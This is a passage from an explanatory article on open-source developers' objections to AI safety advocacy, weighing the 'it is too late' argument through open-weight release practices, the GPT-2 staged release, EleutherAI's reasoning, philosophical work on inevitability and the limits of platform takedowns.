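# Open-source developers' objections to AI safety advocacy: "it is too late" and "the advocates are not experts"

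## Open-weight models, the people who build on them and the people who want limits

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download and run. Some of the developers and hobbyists who build on such models object to AI safety advocates, who campaign to have advanced AI limited, tested or paused because of the harm it could do. Two recurring objections are that limits come too late because powerful models are already public, and that the advocates are not experts and do not understand what they want to limit. The strength of both objections depends on what a developer releases when it publishes a model and on what advocates ask for, which varies a good deal among them.

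### What a developer publishes

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The model predicts the next word of a text, and a program measures how far off the prediction was and changes the weights slightly to improve it. After this has been repeated over trillions of words, the model can write, translate and program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

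Running a finished model costs far less than training it. One organisation pays for the training, and afterwards anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. The hardware needed varies enormously with the model's size. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in mid-2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). At four bits per weight, it takes up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary home computer can hold in memory. Most people download much smaller models. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing models, put the median size of a downloaded open model in 2025 at 406 million weights, small enough to fit on a phone.

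Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on far fewer examples and at a small fraction of the original cost. A firm might fine-tune a model to draft legal documents, and someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Developers' safeguards against harmful use include training the model to refuse such requests. On their own servers, developers can also filter requests and answers, and monitor use so that they can cut off abusive customers. A user who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters and monitoring, and can try to train the refusals away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore rates the safeguards of open-weight models as easier to remove. It adds that nobody can recall published weights, although a hosting site can take down its own copy.

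A closed model is one that users reach only through its developer's or a partner's servers. Several arrangements fall between complete secrecy and complete publication, and the table condenses the scale from the same report.

| Kind of release | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, internal only | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Closed, through an app | Use the developer's own interface | Midjourney v7 |
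| Closed, through a programming interface | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Closed, with a fine-tuning service | Also adapt the model, on the developer's terms | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download, run and fine-tune the model themselves | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study and repeat the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
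| Fully open | The same, without limits on use | OLMo (Ai2) |

In everyday talk "open source" covers the last three rows, but the strict sense is narrower. The Open Source Initiative is a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source for ordinary software. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition does not require the developer to supply the data themselves, and people in the field still argue about that.

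Several of the best-known "open" models are not open in the strict sense. Meta attaches restrictive licences to its Llama models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1's weights and training methods but not its training data (Smith, Patel and colleagues, *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, 2026). James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford HAI, calls releasing only the weights "open distribution".

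The "too late" objection is about copying, so it applies to any model whose weights have been released. Defenders of openness also say that outsiders can check how a model was made, but this requires the data and code as well, so it is true of far fewer models.

### Who builds on open models

The "open-source community" is several groups with different stakes. Hobbyists are the most visible in online argument. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum where enthusiasts and practitioners discuss running models on their own machines. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort the posts by topic, and read 134 of the busiest discussions closely. Members valued privacy, the reliability of a model that no company can alter or withdraw, freedom from what they saw as censorship, and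 the chance to experiment. They also complained about the steep learning curve and conceded that closed models did some things better. They disagreed about "open source" itself, with "purists" insisting on full replicability or strict licensing and "pragmatists" welcoming any release they could use.

Research collectives want to study models as much as to use them. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open, and is now a non-profit with 15 staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. It supports openness and also works on safety. Its mission statement describes the technology as "both highly promising and potentially dangerous", and its researchers develop safeguards meant to keep working after fine-tuning. EleutherAI objects to leaving the decisions to a handful of companies. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source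 Ecosystem*, its director, Stella Biderman, told a US Senate forum in 2023 that AI safety was "a real and pressing issue" and that commercial safety filters did more to make models look safe than to make them safe. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a Columbia University meeting, likewise presents openness as a benefit to safety work.

Academics depend heavily on what others publish. Biderman told the senators that no American academic institution had trained a language model of 20 billion weights or more. Some non-profits try to meet this need. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026), for example, publishes training data and intermediate versions of its models along with the final weights.

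Platforms benefit from traffic of every kind. In September 2026 NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), said the site had more than 18 million users and 3 million models, and promised to keep it open to every model builder. By Hugging Face's count in the spring, about half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads each, while the top 200 accounted for nearly half of all downloads. Independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Much of their work is adapting other people's models, by fine-tuning them or by storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on smaller machines.

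Start-ups and other businesses mostly want a cheap model that they control, and few choose open models out of loyalty to openness. In May 2026 SlashData, a research firm, and the software non-profit Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Half used both open and closed models, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed. According to Mozilla, cost and privacy were the developers' top reasons for choosing a model.

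Large companies, including Meta, Google, NVIDIA, Alibaba and DeepSeek, train the models that everyone else adapts. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. Companies' positions shift with their interests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the firms that favour closed frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability of their time, but OpenAI has also released open-weight models.

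These differences determine who a given rule would affect. A limit on training the very largest models would bind a few well-funded developers. Hobbyists and most start-ups would feel it later and indirectly, when the next model was not released for download. A limit on publishing weights or on fine-tuning would affect them much sooner.

### What the advocates ask for

PauseAI, a volunteer network coordinated by a non-profit, has one of the most far-reaching programmes. It aims to halt frontier AI development globally "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control", according to its *Theory of Change*. It wants an international treaty to that effect, and it called a demonstration outside the European Parliament for February 2026 to press the EU to start negotiations. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership.

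PauseAI writes in its *FAQ*, "Almost all currently existing AI would be legal under our proposal". The group does not regard current models as a threat to human survival and wants to ban only more powerful general systems.

PauseAI's detailed proposal would restrict open developers more than that answer suggests. The October 2024 version would forbid training general systems "more powerful than GPT-4" unless someone could guarantee their safety (PauseAI, 2024). A system counted as more powerful if it had over 10^12 weights, took over 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Kimi K3 has nearly three times the threshold number of weights. An international agency would also have to approve new training runs above a certain size, such as 1 billion weights, and a university laboratory can easily train a model that large. PauseAI also suggested considering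 limits on publishing more efficient training algorithms, which would restrict the ordinary work of an open research group.

By February 2025 PauseAI (2025) had dropped GPT-4 from its headline demand and was asking for a pause on training "the most powerful general AI systems", a threshold that rises as models improve. In its 2024 text, PauseAI did not demand that anyone delete a model already in circulation. The text made deployment conditional on tests for dangerous capabilities, but left unclear whether a company would need approval to start a new service on an old downloaded model.

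Other advocates ask for less, or for something different. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4. The pause implied no ban on systems already on the market, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The letter also called for oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, which is closer to a reporting duty than a ban.

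Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, want models tested before release. Developers would publish weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable, and access would widen for models that pass. *New AI safety treaty paper out* summarises a plan with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which rules apply. Safety institutes would audit models above it and could pause development if they judged the risks unacceptable. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* goes further, arguing that superintelligence would threaten people everywhere, regardless of who built it, and that a global treaty should stop development before that point.

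*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that proposals to prohibit publishing the weights of sufficiently powerful systems have circulated widely. But in August 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who counts himself among the safety advocates, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that most AI safety organisations had "remained quietly neutral", and that none he knew of made the issue a centrepiece. He added that a few had proposed policies that would rule out open weights as a side effect. Open-source developers could still lose access to new models under such policies. Alexander's account is one insider's impression, and he admitted that he was not fully up to date on the field.

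### From GPT-2 to December 2026

The main events up to December 2026 run as follows.

- 2019: OpenAI publishes its language model GPT-2 in stages, after first withholding the full version for fear of misuse.
- July 2020: Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao found EleutherAI.
- Early 2022: EleutherAI releases GPT-NeoX-20B, for a time the largest open-source language model in the world.
- Early 2023: Meta's first LLaMA model makes running language models at home popular.
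- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its pause letter.
- October 2023: US President Joe Biden signs an executive order that includes reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI.
- 2024: The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concludes that the evidence does not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommends building the capacity to monitor and act.
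- January 2025: President Donald Trump rescinds Biden's order.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, which performs comparably to OpenAI's closed model o1 on a number of benchmarks.
- August 2025: OpenAI releases gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.
- 24 July 2026: Technology companies defend open models in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).
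- 28 July 2026: In a separate letter, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, as Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, recounts.
- September 2026: NVIDIA agrees to buy Hugging Face.

### The objections in everyday form

In conversation, people who raise the "too late" objection say roughly that the weights are already on countless hard drives around the world and no law can delete them. They argue that restrictions would take models away from honest users but not from criminals or foreign laboratories. Alexander gives the slogan version, "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI".

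The non-expert objection is more personal. Developers who raise it say that the people who want a pause have never trained or even fine-tuned a model. They argue that these people do not know what the systems can and cannot do, and so should not be allowed to decide what others may build.

No representative survey of open-source developers' views on safety advocacy has come to light, so it is unknown how many hold either belief. SlashData and Mozilla asked developers about use. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites a poll on banning future open models that could help create weapons of mass destruction, but that poll asked AI experts, who were split. Forum threads are good evidence of which arguments people make and how others answer them, but not of how many people hold those views. In the discussions that Lee and colleagues sampled, the median participant commented once and a small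 core wrote much of the rest.

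## What the "too late" argument claims

People usually put the "too late" objection in a sentence or two. Written out as premises and a conclusion, it runs as follows.

1. Models with the dangerous capability are already public.
2. Nobody can recall public weights.
3. A limit helps only if it keeps the capability from people who would misuse it.
4. So limits on AI are futile.

Few people dispute the second premise. The first is true of only some capabilities. Anyone can already download a model that writes fluent spam, so a rule meant to keep such models private would come too late. But PauseAI's main demand concerns future training, and no one can download a model that hasn't been trained yet. The argument applies to future models only with the further premise that someone will build and publish them regardless of the rules.

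The third premise is unclear about how many people a limit must stop, and for how long. "Keeps the capability from people who would misuse it" could mean all of them, forever, but hardly any law achieves that, and people still find laws against selling poisons or explosives useful. It could also mean enough of them, for long enough to matter, which is a reasonable test. The first two premises do not show that a limit would fail this test, because that requires an estimate of how many people the limit would stop and for how long.

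### Four claims that share the slogan

"It is too late" can mean at least four things, and each can be true where the others are false.

Irreversibility is the claim that a particular model cannot be withdrawn once its weights are out. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later. Stability AI permanently lost control of that model, but the leak did not determine whether anyone would build a better one. For a model still on its developer's servers, irreversibility is a reason to think harder before publishing.

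Inevitability is the claim that someone else will build the same thing. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although OpenAI had not yet published the full-size model and its weights had not leaked.

A limit is unenforceable when no one can make people follow it, but people sometimes follow such limits voluntarily. Connor Leahy, then a student, chose not to publish a GPT-2 replica in the summer of 2019, although nobody could have stopped him.

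The last claim is that one more release adds no harm. Before OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 in November 2019, people in a survey gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next-largest version, which was already public. OpenAI counted the small difference as a reason to publish. The same reasoning would not justify publishing a model far more capable than any already available.

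These claims count against different policies. The irreversibility claim defeats the case for ordering a published model withdrawn, and the no-added-harm claim weakens the case for banning the release of an equally capable one. Neither applies to a limit on training more capable models, so an opponent of that kind of limit has to argue that such models are inevitable or that the limit can't be enforced.

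### "This genie's out of the bottle"

The closest study of how open-source developers reason about this predates current language models. In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 members of a project that makes software for deepfakes, videos in which one person's face is swapped for another's. They chose the project as an extreme case because people dispute the ethics of deepfakes and because the project's leaders had publicly opposed pornographic and deceptive uses. The interviewees included developers, moderators and users, with a median of seven years' programming experience and two years in AI.

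Many interviewees thought further development was inevitable because the original face-swapping code had already spread so widely. They said that if their project closed, people would use a competitor. Someone had probably used the software to try to influence an election, and one leader said they would have found another program without it. Some accepted that stopping work would "delay" the technology but saw no use in delay.

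The project's licence strengthened this sense of helplessness. The project used the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone use the code for any purpose and requires published modifications to carry the same terms. Members believed they could no longer switch to a stricter licence, and Widder and colleagues agree that this would effectively have required consent from many anonymous past contributors. One of the leaders who lamented the lack of control had helped choose the licence. A moderator said giving up open source would "kill the project" by cutting off free help and ideas.

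Members had also discussed a filter to block pornographic images and a watermark to identify fakes. Many saw no point, because anyone could read the source code and remove the restriction. One leader feared that users would move to a "fork", a separately maintained copy, with no ethical rules or moderation. Another member contrasted open-source software with deepfake apps that run on a company's servers, where the operator can filter what people upload. One interviewee disagreed that filters were pointless. He said people who wanted to make abusive pornography mostly cared about the result and not about how the software worked, so built-in restrictions would stop many of them, though not "very good programmers".

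Some interviewees thought laws against deepfakes were naive. They expected people elsewhere to ignore the laws and banned software to keep circulating in secret. One recalled that copies of a program used by music pirates multiplied after GitHub, the main site for sharing code, took it down. The person who used the genie metaphor was rejecting bans on anything that merely "could be dangerous".

The leaders did have some influence over misuse. They refused technical help to people making pornography and banned some who asked. They also came under outside pressure. Google removed the project from its search results, and GitHub put it behind a login page. According to one leader, the project's public ethical statements were a response to this pressure, and GitHub required a code of conduct before it would lift the restriction. These measures didn't erase the software, but they made it harder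 to find and changed how the project was run, which counts against the view that nothing short of complete control has any effect. Enforcement was also uneven. Leaders complained that a rival project linked openly to a pornographic site and had apparently escaped the same treatment.

Eleven interviews in one project cannot show how common these beliefs are. Widder and colleagues warn against generalising to other open-source communities and note that what people say in interviews may differ from what they do. All the interviewees were men, whereas most deepfakes online put women into pornography without their consent, so the interviews included few of the people most likely to be harmed. The software also cost little to copy and rewrite, whereas few organisations can afford to train a leading language model. The study is good evidence of how people who accept the argument reason about it.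 Widder and colleagues propose testing whether technical restrictions last and whether licences that forbid harmful uses have any effect, rather than assuming that they fail.

### GPT-2 and the months before a copy appeared

The first large public test of the argument was GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million weights. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI published the version with 355 million weights in May, the one with 774 million in August and the one with 1.5 billion in November.

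Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, responded within days. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that anyone could train the full model in a month on 80 rented processors for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Withholding the weights would therefore shut out small organisations and leave defenders without the tool, but would not stop the most dangerous attackers, such as a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign.

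Howard also saw value in waiting, because replication would probably take at least a couple of months, which would give people "some breathing room" to prepare. The comparison was with computer security, where researchers who find a flaw are expected to warn those affected before publishing the details. Howard concluded, "Frankly, I don't know," about whether OpenAI should release the model.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, also expected an equivalent of GPT-2 to be online within a few months, but he supported withholding the model in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He argued that withholding it would give lawmakers some chance to respond and let researchers practise making such decisions while the stakes were fairly low.

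Leahy, a student, nearly ended the wait by training a model of GPT-2's full size on free computing time from Google and announcing that its weights would be published on 1 July. After talking with OpenAI staff and other researchers, Leahy decided that researchers needed a habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before someone built a truly dangerous model. The replica was poor. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 109.47 to GPT-2's 8.63, where lower is better. In an *Addendum* to the announcement, Leahy doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had already released, but withheld it partly because publishing it would undercut the message about respecting safety concerns. The decision therefore had more to do with norms than with keeping a dangerous capability out of circulation.

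Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, succeeded that August. Neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes adapting another group's published code and using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. Their model performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they reported. They released the weights, reasoning that many others could also replicate GPT-2 and that large language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

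The forecasters were right that a copy would appear, but it took about six months, and several groups that could have published one in that time held back. Hugging Face decided against releasing the large model, and the University of Washington and Ai2 released their own text generator, Grover, in stages. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible", although it was assessing its own policy.

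OpenAI's partners used the delay to study GPT-2, and one group fine-tuned it to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. By November the company had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The value of the delay is uncertain, because if little misuse followed the public releases, there may have been little to prevent.

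Cost also stopped being a barrier. By June 2024, anyone could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for about $20, according to Willison (2024). Looking back that month, Jack Clark, who had worked at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, compared AI risk to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when.

### EleutherAI's case for releasing a larger model

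Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, which made the fullest early version of the "too late" argument in a 2021 essay defending its plan to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's next and much larger model. EleutherAI argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, because the paper showed that the method was simple and others only had to spend the money. The essay cited an OpenAI estimate that its lead was about six months at best, and listed six large models from other organisations, including Huawei's PanGu-α and the Korean HyperCLOVA.

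EleutherAI also wrote in the essay that it expected the top 1% of dangerous actors to cause over 99% of the damage. If those actors are governments and well-funded groups that can train their own models, withholding weights inconveniences everyone except them. EleutherAI concluded that keeping the technology from bad actors was "futile" and that society would do better to study it.

The argument depends heavily on that 1%, and the essay gave no data for either percentage. The assumption is plausible for state propaganda. It fits deepfake pornography badly if, as an interviewee in Widder and colleagues' study said, many abusers have little interest in the technology and use whatever is easiest. Small obstacles can prevent much of the harm when it comes from many people with few skills.

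EleutherAI's own record also shows that a rich company and a public project can replicate a model at quite different times. EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022, nearly two years after the GPT-3 paper, and it had about a ninth as many weights as GPT-3.

EleutherAI, though committed to openness, applied the "too late" argument only to models at about GPT-3's level of capability. It was confident that models of that scale could not end the world, because GPT-3 already existed and had not done so. In its view, access to them would let researchers do safety work before more dangerous models arrived. But the group said it "would not release" a model with a quadrillion weights, thousands of times more than GPT-3, if it somehow had one, because no one could know what the system might do. People who quote the argument against any limit go further than EleutherAI did.

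### Howard on enforcement and power

By 2023 Howard had become more certain and was writing about law instead of a single company's choice. He criticised *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper many of whose authors were connected to OpenAI and Google. It proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences to develop them. The European Parliament's draft of the AI Act contained related ideas.

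*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues that no one can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as no one can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee must therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow only a restricted service. The few people with the full model then have a large advantage over everyone else. Others will want it too, and they can bribe or blackmail an employee for the weights or spend about $100 million to train their own model. Howard feared a society in which companies, governments and criminals had the most powerful technology in history and ordinary citizens did not.

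The essay also calls limits on training computation "impossible to enforce". Graphics processors are used both to train models and to run computer games, and gamers owned more of this computing capacity than AI developers did. Volunteers could link their machines over the internet, as they had for scientific projects such as Folding@home. Stopping them would require surveillance of personal computers everywhere. Howard preferred regulating risky uses, requiring disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protecting places such as chemical laboratories.

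The two halves of this case are in some tension. If nobody can control the spread of models, a licensing law cannot leave them in a few hands. A law that did so would have kept them from many people, possibly including many who would misuse them. Howard can reply that the law would restrict honest citizens but not thieves or governments. That worry is coherent and serious, but it implies that the law would have bad effects, not that it would have no effect. A defender of licensing would then have to show that the law would prevent enough misuse to justify concentrating power.

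Theft is also a problem for another step in Howard's argument. Howard argues that only using a model can do harm, not developing it, so the law should regulate use. But if weights are as easy to steal as Howard says, training a dangerous model creates something thieves can take, and a rule about use would apply to them only after they had taken it.

Howard conceded that organising so many volunteers with home computers would be difficult, and he named no leading model produced this way. According to the essay, the best open models of July 2023 were still behind GPT-4.

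Howard also urged patience in the essay, writing "We have time" and citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. Few forecasters would give a figure that low now. Even if the forecast is right, it supports waiting to regulate because the dangerous systems are far off, which is nearly the opposite of saying that it is too late to limit them.

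### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Philosophers examined the excuse of inevitability long before language models existed. Jonathan Glover discussed it in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", which also appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). His main example is a scientist offered work on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the research should not happen but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job. Glover pointed out that a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same. Most people reject the excuse in those cases, but anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find it hard to refute.

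Part of Glover's answer concerns harms that build up gradually. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl. Every bowl holds a hundred beans, so the villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any one villager. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the noticeable harm rather than none of it, and called this the principle of divisibility. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for students, contrasts such cases with elections, where one vote changes the result only at the exact threshold for victory.

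The principle applies to open models where each release makes misuse slightly easier. One developer publishes a model, another shrinks it to fit on a laptop, and a third writes a simple installer. Each can truthfully say their own contribution was tiny. The principle applies less well to the Brown students' defence, because they thought many others could publish an equivalent of GPT-2. If someone had done so the next day, holding back would have delayed such a release by at most a day.

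Glover looked to side effects in cases of pure substitution. A scientist who refuses the weapons job can do more useful research, and can campaign against such work without seeming a hypocrite. Refusing on principle may also influence colleagues. Some of these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover called these spirals. A party that loses votes looks hopeless and loses more, so a vote that cannot change the result of one election may still affect the next. Leahy's reason for withholding a weak replica has the same form, since the main value of withholding it lay in making the next refusal more likely.

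Glover accepted that side effects are not always reason enough to refuse a job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job prospects might influence nobody by refusing, and the consequences could then favour taking the job. Glover was also unimpressed by refusing merely to keep one's own hands clean when others would suffer for it. A developer can therefore sometimes use the excuse honestly, after checking that the substitute really exists and that the decision will not affect what others do.

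The excuse that "someone else will" is much weaker against a law than against a personal appeal. It assumes that other developers are free to act, and a law that applies to every developer is meant to remove that freedom. A critic of the law must then show that enough developers would escape it. The argument is now that the law can't be enforced, and whether that is true depends on how many organisations can train the model and whether governments can find them.

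### Technologies that people held back

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts used historical examples to argue against the claim that advanced AI is inevitable. She was writing mainly for people who already feared it but dismissed slowing it as hopeless. She listed valuable technologies that societies have delayed or barely pursued for safety or ethical reasons, including human cloning, nuclear power and geoengineering. Genetic engineers themselves organised a moratorium on some early experiments. US regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

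Some of this restraint happened without a treaty. Grace knew of no explicit agreement between countries against genetically changing human embryos, but few have pursued it, and China imprisoned a person who edited the genes of babies there. Commercial incentives can also be weaker than they look in hindsight. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

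These cases refute the general claim that people will build every valuable technology as soon as they can. They are less useful for judging a technology that, unlike a nuclear reactor, anyone can download and copy. Restraint held best in Grace's examples where the work needed laboratories, licences or professional standing, so her examples apply better to training very large models than to copying finished ones. The strep A case also shows that caution can lead to deaths. Grace argued only that the idea of slowing AI deserved a serious hearing, and claimed no strong view on whether any particular attempt was wise.

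Her most useful point against the "too late" argument is that people who discussed AI risk tended to treat partial effects as nothing: "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time". They also considered regulation worthless unless it stopped every dangerous project. The deepfake developers who said that restrictions would only "delay" things reasoned the same way, as does anyone who reads the third premise as requiring a limit that never fails.

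### What a delay is worth

Delaying a model's release can be valuable even if the release is certain. Suppose misuse of a model would do 10 units of harm a year and ordinary use would bring 4 units of benefit. Holding the model back for two years then prevents a net 12 units of harm, even if nobody uses the time for anything and the model comes out unchanged. If the two figures were reversed, the same delay would lose a net 12 units of benefit. Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends on how harmful the model is compared with its benefits, not on whether it will eventually appear, and the two sides disagree about that comparison for most models released so far.

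A delay may also change how much harm the model does once it arrives. The breathing room Howard described in 2019 was a chance to prepare defences, and Zelikman hoped that lawmakers would use it. But Zelikman was doubtful about a fixed period, and would have favoured a delay of some months only if law and the research community would deal with the problem in that time. If nobody acts during a delay, it prevents only the harm the model would have done in those months.

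Cohen and EleutherAI thought waiting could make the later harm worse, because the people who build defences need the model too. This objection is strongest when outsiders get no access at all. OpenAI gave GPT-2 to four research partners before its full release, and developers can do the same with stronger models, though the company then decides who counts as a defender. Grace lists other ways a slowdown could backfire. A slowdown might hold back the most careful developers and let reckless ones take the lead, or it might come too early, if safety research is most productive just before dangerous systems arrive.

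Some people Grace had heard from considered slowing AI futile against the most extreme risks because "you'll probably just die a few years later". Even if that happened, a few more years of life for everyone would be worth a great deal, and the forecast depends on nobody learning anything in those years that improves the odds.

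## Whether a published model can be withdrawn or made safe to publish

The least disputed part of the "too late" argument is that nobody can recall public weights, and this is close to literally true. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI put the full weights of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face on 27 July 2026. The licence, a modified MIT licence, let anyone download, change and run the model. If Moonshot had changed its mind a day later, it could have deleted its own page, but not the copies other people had already made. How much this matters depends on how easily people can find and run a copy, and on what the model could do when its developer uploaded it.

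### What happens after an upload

Anyone with a copy of a model can pass it on, and Özcan and colleagues point out that this can continue indefinitely. If the developer of an open-weight model finds a flaw, they can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can fix it for every user at once.

Users soon upload fine-tuned and compressed versions of a published model under new names, so deleting the original does not remove them. Some uploaders strip out the safeguards that the developer added after training. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions without safeguards, and that there are hundreds of OpenAI's gpt-oss alone.

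Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. This is a sensible test to run before an irreversible release, because it examines the model as hostile users will modify it. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI set its own standard and had no outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

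A developer can forbid harmful uses in the licence, but it can do little to enforce the terms against people it cannot identify or sue. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway, according to Özcan and colleagues.

### What a hosting platform can take down

In the summer of 2022, the machine learning researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI, on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously racist 4chan board. He used the resulting chatbot to post more than 30,000 times on the same board, and uploaded the model to Hugging Face as "GPT-4chan". *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how the platform reacted. Visitors could at first download the model with one click or try it in their browser. Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue,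 said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser version and the one-click set-up. Staff later decided to block access completely.

Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case at the time. By the summer of 2023 it restricted a long list of content, including malware, code for breaking into computers, sexual material made without the consent of the people shown, and anything that promotes weapons development. Gorwa and Veale note that EU product-safety rules also allow regulators to order takedowns. British law on indecent images of children covers data that someone could convert into such an image, so some image generators may be illegal to distribute.

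GPT-4chan was an easy case because its name made its purpose obvious. Moderators can judge a model by its maker's intent, by misuse discovered later, or by what people are likely to do with it. Gorwa and Veale consider intent the easiest to assess, since the maker usually states it, while the alternatives require monitoring or foresight that platforms mostly lack. Takedowns are therefore best suited to models built for a bad purpose and poorly suited to the powerful general models that most safety advocates worry about.

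A platform can remove its own copy of a model, along with the search listing, the instructions and the trial version, but it can't remove anything that people keep elsewhere. There seems to be no good measurement of how much a takedown reduces a model's use. The deepfake project that Widder and colleagues studied suggests some effect, because its software became harder to find after Google and GitHub acted. People with only a casual interest in a model will often give up or choose another, but a determined group will ask around until someone sends it the file.

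File size also affects how easily people can keep sharing a model after it is removed. At 100 megabits per second, a 13.5-gigabyte model takes about 18 minutes to download, and a 1.4-terabyte one takes about 31 hours. Hobbyists can easily keep sharing the smaller model among themselves. Anyone who offered the larger one to thousands of strangers would have to pay for a lot of storage and traffic.

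### Having the file and running the model

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) distinguishes between whether a model is available and whether people have the money, hardware and skill to use it. This distinction matters a great deal for the largest models. The paper's contributors included people from Hugging Face and EleutherAI, as well as Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on AI risk.

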